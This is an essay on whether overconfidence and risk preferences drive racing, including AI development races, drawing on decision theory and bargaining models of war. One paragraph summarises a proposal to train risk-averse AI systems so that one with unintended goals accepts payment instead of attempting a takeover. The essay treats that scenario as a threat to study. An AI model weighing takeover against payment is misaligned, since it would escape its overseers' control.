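# Overconfidence about winning as a cause of racing among risk-averse rivals

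## Why risk-averse rivals should prefer a guaranteed share, and where beliefs enter

Racing means competing to reach a decisive capability first, sacrificing safety or a settlement the rivals could have had instead. Governments have raced for weapons and companies for markets, and both now compete to build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI). When the prize is very large, rivals have a simple economic reason not to race. Someone who already stands to become enormously rich has little reason to risk that fortune for a chance of becoming twice as rich. Rivals in that position should prefer a guaranteed share, meaning a settlement that gives each of them a fixed part of the gains regardless of who would have won.

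The weak point in the case against racing is that it depends on how likely each rival thinks it is to win, and people often misjudge their chances. Overconfidence could lead rivals to race when they would have settled if their beliefs had been accurate.

### Utility and risk aversion

Economists usually analyze such choices with expected utility theory. Utility is a number for how much an actor values an outcome. A gamble's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to the theory, a rational actor picks the option with the highest expected utility.

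According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Bernoulli argued in 1738 that an extra coin adds less utility the richer a person already is. Utility of this kind is called concave because its curve, plotted against wealth, rises less steeply as wealth grows.

Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, illustrates the consequence with a coin flip between winning £5,000 and losing £5,000. Suppose a person starts with £10,000 and has logarithmic utility, a common concave form in which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. Winning then adds 0.41 units of utility and losing removes 0.69, so the person refuses the flip even though its average gain is zero. They would value accepting it exactly as much as having £8,660 for certain, an amount called the gamble's certainty equivalent. An actor is risk-averse when the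 certainty equivalent is below the average outcome, here £10,000.

Concave utility can't explain every kind of caution. Stefánsson reviews a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who, however rich they are, turn down a 50-50 bet to win $105 or lose $100. If concave utility is the whole reason, they must also turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $2,000 or win any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so something else, perhaps a special dislike of losses, must contribute to caution when stakes are small. This problem matters little for an argument about enormous stakes. A more serious objection is that two people can value money identically and still disagree about a bet, because one enjoys gambling and the other detests it. Utility can also be concave over some ranges of wealth and convex over others. It is a fairly big assumption that a head of government or a chief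 executive is risk-averse about the prizes in a technology race.

### Drexler's argument

The engineer Eric Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, applies concave utility to a world that AI has made vastly richer. "Paretotopian" is his word for futures in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost no one is worse off. Drexler starts with two actors dividing a fixed stock of resources, so one's gain is the other's loss, and then supposes that the stock grows.

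Drexler makes the point with diagrams. To reconstruct the arithmetic, suppose each actor starts with half of the stock and has logarithmic utility. The table gives each actor's new holdings as a multiple of the old, with the change in utility in brackets.

| Share of the new total | Total grows by 50% | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 times (+0.99) | 1,800 times (+7.50) |
| 50% | 1.5 times (+0.41) | 1,000 times (+6.91) |
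| 10% | 0.3 times (−1.20) | 200 times (+5.30) |

With 50% growth, an actor that grabs a 90% share more than doubles its gain in utility and leaves the other with less than a third of what it had, so there is a strong incentive to fight. With thousandfold growth, the same grab adds less than a tenth to an already huge gain, and even the actor left with 10% is 200 times as rich as before. Securing a substantial share then matters far more than enlarging it. Drexler adds that grabbing provokes opposition and perhaps a war that destroys everything, while a division that looks reasonably fair attracts support.

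Drexler acknowledges that this argument leaves some things out. Some goods are positional, valuable only because others have less of them, and growth cannot give everyone a higher rank. Drexler answers that the rich can stay proportionally richer while everyone lives very well. This helps with status but not with the desire for power over other people, which Drexler concedes "remains problematic". On security, Drexler asserts that defense can be made stable even between actors with very unequal resources, but leaves the demonstration to further work. The case for a guaranteed share depends heavily on that assertion, because a half share is not guaranteed if a stronger rival can take it later.

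The argument also depends on the position from which an actor judges the gains, which Drexler discusses in a footnote. In the table, moving from 50% to 90% adds the same 0.59 in both columns because logarithmic utility values equal proportional gains equally. Going from $100 million to $200 million counts for as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. Drexler observes that most people on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling what they have than about doubling a windfall, and infers that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which it is judged. The argument therefore needs actors who in effect make one decision about the whole expansion, judged from their current position. Real races may not meet this condition, because they can last for years, and an actor that has already become a hundred times richer may find the next doubling as tempting as the first.

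### Where the probability comes in

Nobody offers a rival 90% of the future. What the rival can choose is a sure half, or a race that might bring in nearly everything and might bring in very little. Write p for the probability of winning. The two options are then worth:

- guaranteed share: u(share)
- race: p × u(win) + (1 − p) × u(lose)

Suppose the winner takes all the gains from a thousandfold expansion and the loser keeps only its old holdings. The winner becomes about 2,000 times richer, for a utility gain of 7.60, and the loser gains nothing. For evenly matched rivals, p is one half, so the race has an expected utility gain of 3.80, compared with 6.91 for the guaranteed share. A rival would value the race about as much as becoming 45 times richer for certain, while the settlement would make it 1,000 times richer. The race becomes more attractive as p rises, and at a high enough p it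 is better than the settlement.

What the loser receives also matters, more than Drexler's presentation suggests. Suppose the loser still gets 10% of the new total. Relative to an even split, winning 90% then adds 0.59 to log utility and losing subtracts 1.61, whether the total has grown by half or a thousandfold. Under plain logarithmic utility, therefore, abundance gives a rival more reason to settle only if it expects that the loser might miss out on the abundance.

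Drexler gave an earlier version of the argument in a talk at the EA Global conference in 2018, where he said that the gains from trying to grab everything are negative after allowing for risk. He gave no figure for the chance of success, but he assumed that "if you fight over stuff, you probably lose." Someone who expects to win will not accept that assumption.

The odds at a roulette table are known, but in a race for a new technology, as in betting on a football match, people have to form their own opinion of the odds. For such cases economists use Leonard Savage's version of the theory, in which, as Stefánsson explains, the probabilities in the formula are the decision-maker's own. A leader who has a 50% chance of winning but believes it is 95% will therefore make the same choice as a leader whose chance really is 95%. The leader may be thoroughly risk-averse and reason correctly from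 the mistaken estimate.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

"Overconfidence" covers several different errors, and they don't all push p upward. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three.

Overestimation is thinking one's ability or chance of success is higher than it is, as when a student who got three quiz questions right thinks they got five. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when a student expects the top score but half the class did better. Overprecision is being too certain that one's judgments are right, whether those judgments are optimistic or pessimistic. Researchers typically measure it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile. In many studies, these ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

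Unlike overestimation and overplacement, overprecision doesn't favor one's own side. Suppose a company believes it is two months ahead of its rival, and the correct margin of error (one standard deviation of a normal distribution) is six months. Its chance of being ahead is about 63%, but if it thinks the margin is one month, it will put that chance at about 98%. If it believes it is two months behind, the same mistake lowers its estimate from 37% to 2%. Overprecision makes a slight favorite nearly certain it will win and a slight underdog nearly certain it will lose, so on its own it could as easily produce a settlement as a race.

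Overestimation and overplacement often don't occur together. Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, some easy, some middling and some very hard, and paid them partly for accurate guesses about their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On easy quizzes, the students underestimated their own scores by 0.22 points on average but overplaced themselves by 0.48. On hard quizzes, where the average score was below one, they overestimated their scores by 0.79 and underplaced themselves by 1.36. These errors persisted despite 18 rounds of feedback. Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. Ranges in which the students had about 90% confidence contained the true score 73% of the time.

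In Moore and Healy's explanation, which does not require vanity, people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less. Someone who expected to get five questions right and then takes a very hard quiz will lower their estimate of their own score, but not enough. They will lower their estimate of everyone else's score even less, and so conclude that they did worse than others. In one earlier study that Moore and Healy cite, participants on average gave themselves a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. If two rivals both think this way, their estimates of their own chances add up to 12%. This is the opposite of mutual optimism, in which the estimates add up to more than 100%.

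Students answering hard trivia questions tend to overestimate their own scores but underestimate how they rank against others. Governments and companies are very different from students taking a quiz, but building a new technology is also hard. If the pattern carried over, developers would be too optimistic about their own progress and too pessimistic about their position in the field. This complicates the simple explanation that overconfidence drives racing, because winning a race depends on relative position. Evidence that companies miss their own deadlines, for instance, would show that they overestimate their own progress, but it would be weak evidence that they overrate their chances against a competitor.

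The errors may still cluster in certain people. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, report that all three forms share a common core that is stable over time and correlates with traits such as narcissism. This is consistent with Moore and Healy, because a hard task can push overestimation and overplacement in opposite directions for people in general while some individuals remain higher than their peers on both. If the finding holds up, it matters who decides whether to race.

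### Positive illusions

Much of the writing on war uses an older idea, positive illusions. In *Illusion and Well-Being*, Taylor and Brown (1988) gave that name to an inflated self-image, an exaggerated sense of control and unrealistic optimism about the future. They cite studies in which most people rate themselves above average, even as drivers, and in which students describe themselves more favorably than observers do. People also treat their own group as better than others, even when experimenters have assigned the groups on a trivial basis. They believe they have more influence over dice when they throw the dice themselves. And most people think that good things, such as a well-paid job or a gifted child, are more likely to happen to them than to their peers, and that accidents and illness are less likely.

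These illusions all involve seeing oneself or one's prospects too favorably. They overlap with overestimation and overplacement but don't include overprecision. Moore and Healy's results also suggest that the three illusions are less general than they seem, since the most striking better-than-average findings come from easy tasks like driving and getting along with others. People tend to rate themselves below average at hard tasks like juggling or riding a unicycle.

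Taylor and Brown thought the illusions were mostly good for people. Someone who expects to succeed tries harder and for longer, which can partly make the expectation come true. This benefit is limited in a contest, because one side's extra effort raises its chances only by lowering the other's. If both sides try harder, their odds may not change.

In *Overconfidence and War*, the political scientist Dominic Johnson extends the idea from individuals to governments. Johnson argues that rational states should agree about which of them is stronger and so have no need to fight, but that real states fight because their leaders, like people in general, tend to hold flattering beliefs.

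### Racing without overconfidence

Rivals can also race without any such weakness. Each may have private information about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Each may expect the other to accept its share of the settlement and keep racing in secret. Or they may fear falling behind, because a rival's victory seems likely or intolerable whatever their own chances are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which competitive incentives alone lead firms to race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) once the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving it has negative expected value.

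## How much overconfidence it takes to make a risk-averse actor race

A rival that maximizes expected utility takes a guaranteed share s whenever

u(s) ≥ p × u(W) + (1 − p) × u(L)

Here W and L are what the winner and the loser end up with, and p is again the rival's own estimate of its chance of winning. Rearranging gives the estimate at which the rival is indifferent:

p* = [u(s) − u(L)] / [u(W) − u(L)]

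The actor races if it thinks its chance of winning is above p*. The denominator is the utility gained by winning rather than losing, and the numerator is the utility gained by settling rather than losing. If settling provides 90% of the gain from winning, racing makes sense only for an actor that thinks it has less than a 10% chance of losing.

In other words, a rival accepts any share at least as large as its certainty equivalent for the race. So two rivals can settle only if their certainty equivalents add up to no more than the total they have to divide.

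### Two rivals dividing 1,000 units

Suppose two rivals each have 1 unit of wealth. If they race, the winner ends up with 1,000 and the loser stays at 1. If they settle, they divide 1,000 units however they like. With logarithmic utility, an outcome of 1 has a utility of zero, so a rival who believes it will win with probability p has an expected utility of p × log(1,000) from racing. This equals log(1,000^p), so the certainty equivalent of the race is 1,000^p. The table gives the smallest share a rival would accept under three utility functions.

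| Believed chance of winning | Logarithmic | Square root | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | 266 | 501 |
| 70% | 126 | 503 | 700 |
| 80% | 251 | 650 | 800 |
| 90% | 501 | 816 | 900 |
| 99% | 933 | 981 | 990 |

Evenly matched rivals with logarithmic utility would each settle for 32 units out of 1,000 rather than race. If both think they have an 80% chance of winning, at least one is badly wrong, but each still asks for only 251 units, so many divisions would satisfy both. Once both put their chances at about 90%, each asks for just over half and no division can satisfy both.

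Square-root utility is also concave, but it flattens out more slowly, and rivals who have it can't agree once each puts its own chance of winning at about 70%. With linear utility, meaning no risk aversion, the figure is about 50%, so even slight mutual optimism prevents a deal. Strongly risk-averse rivals can be quite overconfident and still settle, unless they are nearly certain of winning.

Growing confidence also leads a rival to demand a larger share long before it makes a deal impossible. A rival that is 99% sure of winning asks for 933 units. It can still reach an agreement with an opponent that puts its own chance at 60% and would accept 63 units, even though their estimates add up to 159%. One very overconfident party may therefore get a lopsided settlement instead of a race.

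Overprecision can produce this near-certainty. The company described earlier, which believes it is two months ahead, should put its chance of being ahead at 63%, but it understates its margin of error and arrives at 98%. If being ahead meant winning, a company with logarithmic utility should value the race at 78 units but would value it at 871. A rival that agrees about who is ahead and is just as overprecise will put its own chance at 2% and accept almost anything, so the two can still settle. If each believes it is the one two months ahead, they race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion with a model of two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. When the states are more certain about what building it requires, the front-runner becomes more confident and racing becomes more attractive. Moderate uncertainty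 widens the conditions under which pausing is rational.

Estimates of 90% are not rare and can be far off. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that statements national security officials thought 90% likely to be true were true 58% of the time. An equally large error about the chance of winning would make a race worth 55 units seem worth 501.

### How risk-averse people are

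The threshold depends heavily on how concave utility is. Economists often measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for linear utility, 0.5 for square-root utility and 1 for logarithmic utility.

*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. The average risk-aversion coefficient for gains was 0.33, which implies less risk aversion than square-root utility. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collected 1,021 estimates that other economists had derived from consumption data. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger estimates, it put the average at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

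These coefficients give very different thresholds when applied to an even split of the 1,000 units. The right-hand column shows the thresholds if the loser ends up with 100 units.

| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Threshold if the loser has 1 | Threshold if the loser has 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 50% | 44% |
| 0.33 | 62% | 53% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 70% | 57% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 90% | 70% |
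| 2 | 99.9% | 89% |

Someone with the average coefficient from the first study would give up an even split once they put their chance of winning at 62%, which takes only modest overconfidence if the true odds are even. With a coefficient of 2, hardly any estimate short of certainty would be enough. It isn't obvious which coefficient to use for a government or a large company. The consumption data seem closer to decisions about a person's whole standard of living, but they still concern people managing their own money, while a head of government mostly risks other people's money.

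The choice of utility function also determines how much abundance helps. The hope in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* is that a vastly larger total will make rivals content with a share. If the prize grows from 1,000 units to a million, the confidence of winning an actor needs to race rather than accept an even split rises from 90% to 95% with logarithmic utility, but only from 69.8% to 70.7% with square-root utility. A larger prize therefore does little to deter actors whose utility flattens as slowly as the square root.

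### Optimism against risk aversion in an experiment

In *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, the economist David Dickinson points out that optimism and risk aversion can cancel out. His example is a bargainer with square-root utility who will receive either 100 or 200, with equal chances, if talks fail. With accurate beliefs, this person would settle for 146, but if they believe the chance of getting 200 is 54%, they hold out for 150, just as a risk-neutral person with accurate beliefs would. A little optimism is enough here because the better outcome is only twice the worse one, compared with a thousand times in the example above.

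A government that refuses a settlement may be overconfident, or it may not mind the risk. You can't tell which from the refusal alone, so anyone trying to explain a real race needs separate evidence about what the government's leaders believed.

Dickinson therefore measured both optimism and risk aversion in the laboratory. Sixty-three pairs bargained over how to divide $2 in each of 15 rounds. Each person had earlier chosen between safer and riskier lotteries, to measure their risk aversion. In ten rounds, if a pair failed to agree, a computer drew the outcome at random from a distribution centered on an even split, a score of 500. Buyers did better with lower scores and sellers with higher ones. Everyone had seen 100 sample draws and could earn a small reward for guessing the average correctly. Even so, when the draws varied widely, buyers expected an average of 467 and sellers 537. Pairs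 with more optimistic expectations were significantly more likely to fail to agree. Differences in risk aversion had no significant effect on whether they agreed.

This is decent evidence that people form self-serving expectations even about a random number generator, and that such expectations lead to failed negotiations. It is weaker evidence that optimism overcomes strong risk aversion, because the typical participant was close to risk-neutral, as one would expect when the sums are a dollar or two.

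### Other beliefs that can tip the choice

A rival can judge its chance of winning perfectly and still race by mistake, because the threshold depends on other beliefs too.

A leader can also misjudge the value of losing. If the loser ends up with 100 units, the threshold under logarithmic utility falls from 90% to 70%, or to 73% if those units come out of the winner's 1,000. A leader who wrongly expects the winner to be generous therefore needs much less confidence in winning to race.

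Some models of AI competition suggest that treating losers well discourages racing, although the result above seems to imply the opposite. Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller advantage for the winner leaves more room for a stable pause. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that choose how fast to develop AI while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In the baseline scenario, which uses illustrative numbers, the companies pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Gan attributes 65% of the resulting difference in the probability of catastrophe to the contest for the commercial prize, averaging over two ways of dividing the difference among its causes.

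The disagreement comes from different assumptions about what happens to a rival that holds back. In the 1,000-unit example, that rival gets a guaranteed share, so a better outcome for losers makes racing more attractive but not holding back. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses may lose to one that doesn't, so a better outcome for losers also makes pausing safer. Gan's companies have no settlement to accept or refuse. They choose how fast to go, and have less reason to hurry when less depends on arriving first. Improving the loser's position is therefore a sensible way to slow a race when no reliable settlement is available, but it may backfire when one is.

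Rivals can also misjudge the cost of the contest. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives an example in which two parties can divide $100 peacefully or each pay $20 to fight for all of it. A risk-neutral party offered an even split should fight only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 70%, since 100 × 0.7 − 20 = 50. A cost of that size raises a risk-neutral party's threshold about as much as square-root utility does in the 1,000-unit example. Ordinary costs matter less for an actor with logarithmic utility, whose threshold rises only from 90% to 93% if winning yields 800 units instead of 1,000.

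The risk that the race ends in catastrophe for everyone matters much more. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe is only as bad as losing, and settling avoids it, then a rival certain to beat its opponent has an 85% chance of getting the prize. Logarithmic utility requires 90%, so no amount of confidence about the opponent would justify racing. If the rival thinks it can control the AI it builds and puts the risk at 2%, a 92% chance of beating the opponent is enough.

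The last of these beliefs is about whether the share is guaranteed. Let r be the probability that the settlement holds, and suppose that a rival whose opponent breaks the agreement ends up with the loser's outcome. The threshold is then r × p*. With logarithmic utility and a settlement that is 80% likely to hold, it falls from 90% to 72%. If the settlement is less than about 56% likely to hold, even a rival that correctly puts its chance of winning at 50% will race. Distrust can therefore cause racing just as overconfidence can, and a rival that is both distrustful and somewhat overconfident may race when neither error alone would have been enough.

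*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) contains the same calculation for a different bargain. It proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that a system with unintended goals would accept payment instead of attempting a takeover. In one example, a highly risk-averse system thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success and that humans have a 51% chance of paying as promised. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. If it thought payment was less likely than a successful takeover, no offer would be large enough.

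### Limits of the calculation

Under logarithmic utility, the utility of the loser's outcome falls without limit as that outcome approaches zero, and the threshold approaches 100%. The 90% figure therefore depends partly on the assumption that the loser keeps 1 unit. If the loser kept nothing, the formula would imply that nobody should race if there is any chance of losing. This is unrealistic, since people accept a small risk of losing everything whenever they cross a street. Square-root utility avoids this problem, as does the function in *Risk-Averse AIs*, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), which equals 0 at zero wealth and approaches 1 as wealth grows.

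Expected utility is also only one model of choice. In its best-known competitor, prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and can give probabilities more or less weight than their actual values. Imai and colleagues find that people typically respond too weakly to differences between probabilities, so a 90% chance gets too little weight. Combining their averages with two standard weighting formulas, and counting everything above the initial 1 unit as a gain, gives a threshold of 69% or 73% for an even split, close to the figure for square-root utility.

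Moving the reference point makes a bigger difference. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) finds that people on average weigh losses about 1.955 times as heavily as gains. If a rival already thinks of half the prize as its own, this raises the threshold to 66%, even without concavity. But if it thinks of the whole prize as its own, an even split is a loss of 500 units, and people tend to gamble to avoid losses. With Imai and colleagues' averages for losses, the threshold drops to around 30%, so such a rival would race at even odds without overestimating its chances.

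## Disagreement about relative strength as a cause of failed bargains

Fearon quotes the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who wrote in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." If two governments agreed about who would win, the weaker one could give up what it expected to lose anyway, and both would avoid the damage and expense of fighting.

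Most recent theories of war treat it as a failure of bargaining, an approach that IGCC (2025), a University of California institute for research on conflict, calls the modern paradigm. These theories have to explain why two sides use up resources fighting instead of agreeing to the result that fighting would probably produce.

### The bargaining range

Fearon's 1995 model makes the puzzle precise. States A and B dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the two sides pay costs cA and cB. If both are risk-neutral:

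- A values war at p − cA and prefers any larger share to fighting.
- B values war at 1 − p − cB, so it would rather let A have anything up to p + cB than fight.

Every division that gives A between p − cA and p + cB is therefore better for both sides than war. These divisions make up the bargaining range, whose width is the sum of the two costs. In Fearon's example, the prize is $100 and fighting costs each party $20. Evenly matched parties each value the fight at $30, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

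Risk aversion widens the range of acceptable deals. Fearon points out that two risk-averse states would have deals they both prefer to war even if fighting cost nothing. With square-root utility, for instance, a 50% chance of $100 is worth the same as a guaranteed $25, so both sides would prefer any split that gives each of them between $25 and $75. In the earlier example of evenly matched rivals with logarithmic utility, the range ran from 32 to 968 of the 1,000 units.

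The argument assumes that the rivals can divide the prize. Some prizes can't be divided, such as a throne or being the first company to build something. Fearon doubts that such prizes often make war unavoidable, because the parties can usually add side payments or take turns. He cites Mafia bosses who avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. AI developers could similarly divide the profits from a system that only one of them builds.

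Now suppose that the two sides disagree. A puts its own chance of winning at pA, and B puts its own chance at pB. A demands at least pA − cA and B demands at least pB − cB, so a deal exists only if

pA + pB − 1 ≤ cA + cB

The left-hand side is the amount by which their estimates add up to more than 100%. The table applies this to the $100 example.

| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of its chance | A's minimum | B's minimum | Can they settle? |
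|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $30 | $30 | Yes |
| 70% | 70% | $50 | $50 | Only on an even split |
| 80% | 80% | $60 | $60 | No |
| 90% | 45% | $70 | $25 | Yes |
| 95% | 48% | $75 | $28 | No |

If A puts its own chance of winning at 90% and B puts its own at 45%, they disagree by 35 percentage points and can still settle, because fighting would cost them $40 in total. If the estimates are 95% and 48%, they disagree by 43 points and can't settle, even though B expects to lose. The less fighting costs, the less disagreement is needed to prevent a deal. If fighting cost each party only $5, a disagreement of more than 10 points would rule out a deal between risk-neutral parties.

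### Why rational rivals would go on disagreeing

Blainey's thesis does not itself explain why the two sides disagree, but he attributed the disagreement to irrationality. He wrote of "moods which cannot be grounded in fact" and blamed patriotic fervor and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Fearon asked whether fully rational leaders could also disagree about their relative strength.

Fearon considers three sources of disagreement. Emotion may bias leaders into believing, for example, that their soldiers are braver than the enemy's. War is also complicated, so analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions. Or each side may have private information, such as its war plans or what its allies will do. Only private information counts as a rational source of disagreement under the standard definition of rationality, which Fearon takes from the game theorist John Harsanyi.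 By that definition, two rational people with the same information should assign the same probability to an event, which economists call the common prior assumption.

Private information isn't enough to explain a war, however. Each side knows that the other has evidence it hasn't seen, so it should be wary of its own estimate. The two could also pool what they know, agree on one estimate and find a deal. Fearon argues that they fail to do this because each has an incentive to misrepresent its strength. A weak state may get better terms by pretending to be strong, while a strong state may hide its capabilities so that its enemy can't prepare for them.

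Fearon illustrates this with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately, so the two estimates added up to well over 100%. The Japanese had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much recent reforms had improved their own untested army. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe a Japanese claim that the army was good, because any government in Japan's position would have said so. Russia, confident of its strength, refused to make real concessions.

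Fearon also disputes Blainey's claim that war requires a disagreement over strength. Two states can agree about who would win and still fight because one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. German leaders had already discounted such warnings, and the foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

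### An argument that mutual optimism can't cause war

Two political scientists, Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, took the reasoning about private information further and concluded that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational states at all. They count two states as mutually optimistic when each expects to do better by fighting than by accepting the available settlement. Their result requires three conditions:

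1. Both sides know that war is wasteful.
2. War happens only if both sides choose it. Either can have a negotiated settlement instead, whatever the other does.
3. When war is about to happen, both sides know it, each knows that the other knows, and so on.

Fey and Ramsay introduce the argument with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They then decide simultaneously whether to play. If both agree, the higher number wins 1 from the lower, and each also pays a fee of less than one sixth. If either refuses, nothing happens.

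Suppose Alice rolls a 4. Against a random roll she has three chances in six of winning and two of losing, so playing looks worthwhile. By the same reasoning, Bob will want to play with a 4 or more and refuse with a 3 or less. But Alice's choice matters only if Bob agrees to play, which means he has at least a 4. Her 4 can then tie at best, so she should refuse. Bob can work this out too, so neither plays with a 4. A player with a 5 would then face only fives and sixes, so a 5 also becomes a losing bet. That leaves only sixes, and two players with sixes would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so they never play.

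The general proof has the same structure. In every situation where war would occur, each side must expect to gain at least as much from fighting, after subtracting its costs, as from settling. Because both sides know that war is coming, each can average its expectations over all these situations. On average, then, each side's chance of winning must be at least its share of the settlement plus its cost of fighting. The two sides' chances of winning sum to 1, and so do their shares, so adding the two inequalities gives 1 ≥ 1 + costs, which is impossible if war costs anything.

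If one side learns that its opponent would also rather fight, it should lower its estimate of its chance of winning, because the opponent has probably seen something encouraging that the first side hasn't. In a similar result about trade, economists had already proved that two rational people with a common prior can't both knowingly expect to gain from betting against each other.

Fey and Ramsay show that the result holds even when leaders are irrational in some ways. They can ignore unwelcome news or fail to see what the absence of a warning implies, as long as they never rule out the truth and their information has a certain nested structure. If leaders do rule out the truth, the result can fail. A government that was bound to lose but had ruled out losing could fight an equally optimistic opponent. Extreme overprecision is this kind of error, because it means assigning zero probability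 to things that are true.

### The case for a rational gamble

The theorem is correct, but its second condition is hard to accept for most real conflicts. Poland could not have prevented war in 1939 by choosing to negotiate. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar reject two of the theorem's assumptions: that a state can impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight, and that the terms of peace don't depend on how the two sides behave during the crisis. They show that if either assumption is dropped, war can occur when there is enough optimism.

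In their counterexample, two states each have an even chance of winning a war that costs each of them a quarter of the prize, so war is worth a quarter of the prize to each. The settlement gives one state four fifths and the other one fifth. The state with one fifth would do better by fighting, but in Fey and Ramsay's model its opponent can impose the settlement by choosing to negotiate. Neither side is uncertain about anything, so the peace does not result from inferences that rational leaders draw from each other's willingness to fight.

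Slantchev and Tarar propose a different way for optimism to cause war, which they call the risk-return trade-off. One state makes a final offer to an opponent that may be strong or weak. Suppose the prize is $100, war costs each side $10, and the opponent has a 75% chance of winning if strong and 25% if weak. A strong opponent will then accept no less than $65 to avoid war, and a weak one no less than $15.

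| Offer to the opponent | Proposer's outcome if the opponent is weak | Proposer's outcome if the opponent is strong |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | keeps $35 | keeps $35 |
| $15 | keeps $85 | war, worth $15 on average |

A risk-neutral proposer does better on average with the low offer whenever the chance of a strong opponent is below about 71%. If the opponent is strong, it refuses and war follows, even though neither side has made a mistake. An offer of $65 would have secured peace, but the proposer reasonably judged that it probably didn't need to offer that much.

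Risk aversion makes this gamble less attractive. If the proposer has logarithmic utility and the war outcome is $15 for certain, the low offer is worth making only when the chance of a strong opponent is below about 51%. A risk-averse state will therefore make the higher offer to avoid war in some cases where a risk-neutral one would gamble, but it will still gamble if it is optimistic enough.

Slantchev and Tarar describe a second route to war, through costly signals. A strong state in a crisis wants its opponent to recognize its strength and concede, unlike a bettor with a good hand, who wants to look weak so that the other player will accept the bet. Weak states want the same concession and will bluff, so claims of strength prove little. To be believed, the strong state has to do something a weak one wouldn't dare to do, such as mobilizing its army, and this can itself start the war.

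Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, object that only one side in this model has private information, so the model can at most link war to one side's optimism. They describe their own original conditions as a thought experiment meant to isolate mutual optimism from other causes of war, rather than a realistic picture of a crisis. They also object that Slantchev and Tarar call the proposer optimistic exactly when its beliefs lead it to make the risky offer. That definition nearly guarantees the finding that war requires optimism on both sides.

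*Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (Fey and Ramsay 2016) adds the criticism that once a proposer is optimistic enough to gamble on a low offer, more optimism means less war. In the dollar example, a proposer that correctly sees a 70% chance of a strong opponent makes the low offer and gets a war 70% of the time. A more optimistic proposer that correctly sees only a 10% chance makes the same offer and gets a war 10% of the time. This happens because the proposer's optimism is justified, which is a good reason to distinguish warranted confidence from overconfidence.

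The same paper also considers the case where both sides have private information about their strength. War can then occur even if every version of the proposing state would rather surrender the whole prize than fight, and all but the very strongest versions of its opponent would too. Slightly stronger proposers ask for more to show their strength, and occasionally they face an opponent that won't yield. Slantchev and Tarar's gamble can still explain how rational optimism can lead to war, but their stronger claim that war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic does not hold.

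### When one side can start the contest alone

Fey and Ramsay's later paper, *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), replaces the condition that both sides must choose war with the assumption that either side can start one. They prove that if even one side would be optimistic in any situation, there is some risk of war in every equilibrium in which the players don't randomize. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone.) If both sides planned always to keep the peace, the optimistic side would gain by attacking instead. They also prove that mutual optimism is never necessary for war, since whenever war is possible, it occurs in at least some situations where one side or both would have preferred the settlement.

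Their 2011 draft compares this to offices that two students share. If you see a lit office with two students in it, you might conclude that it takes two to turn on the light, until you see a lit office with only one student in it.

One of their examples concerns a new military technology, such as poison gas in the First World War. A country is equally likely to have the weapon, a defense against it, or neither. An attacker with the weapon beats an unprotected country 90% of the time but beats a protected one only 30% of the time. All other matchups are even. The available settlement is an equal split, and war costs each side less than a fifteenth of the prize.

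Before considering what the other side will do, countries with the weapon and countries with the defense are both optimistic, putting their chances of winning at about 57%. Yet only those with the weapon attack. A country with the defense has an advantage only over an opponent with the weapon, and such an opponent would already have attacked. Against an opponent that has not attacked, the contest would be even at best, and a costly even contest is worse than an equal split. Two protected countries therefore stay at peace although both started out optimistic, while a country with the weapon attacks an unprotected neighbor that is not optimistic about its own chances.

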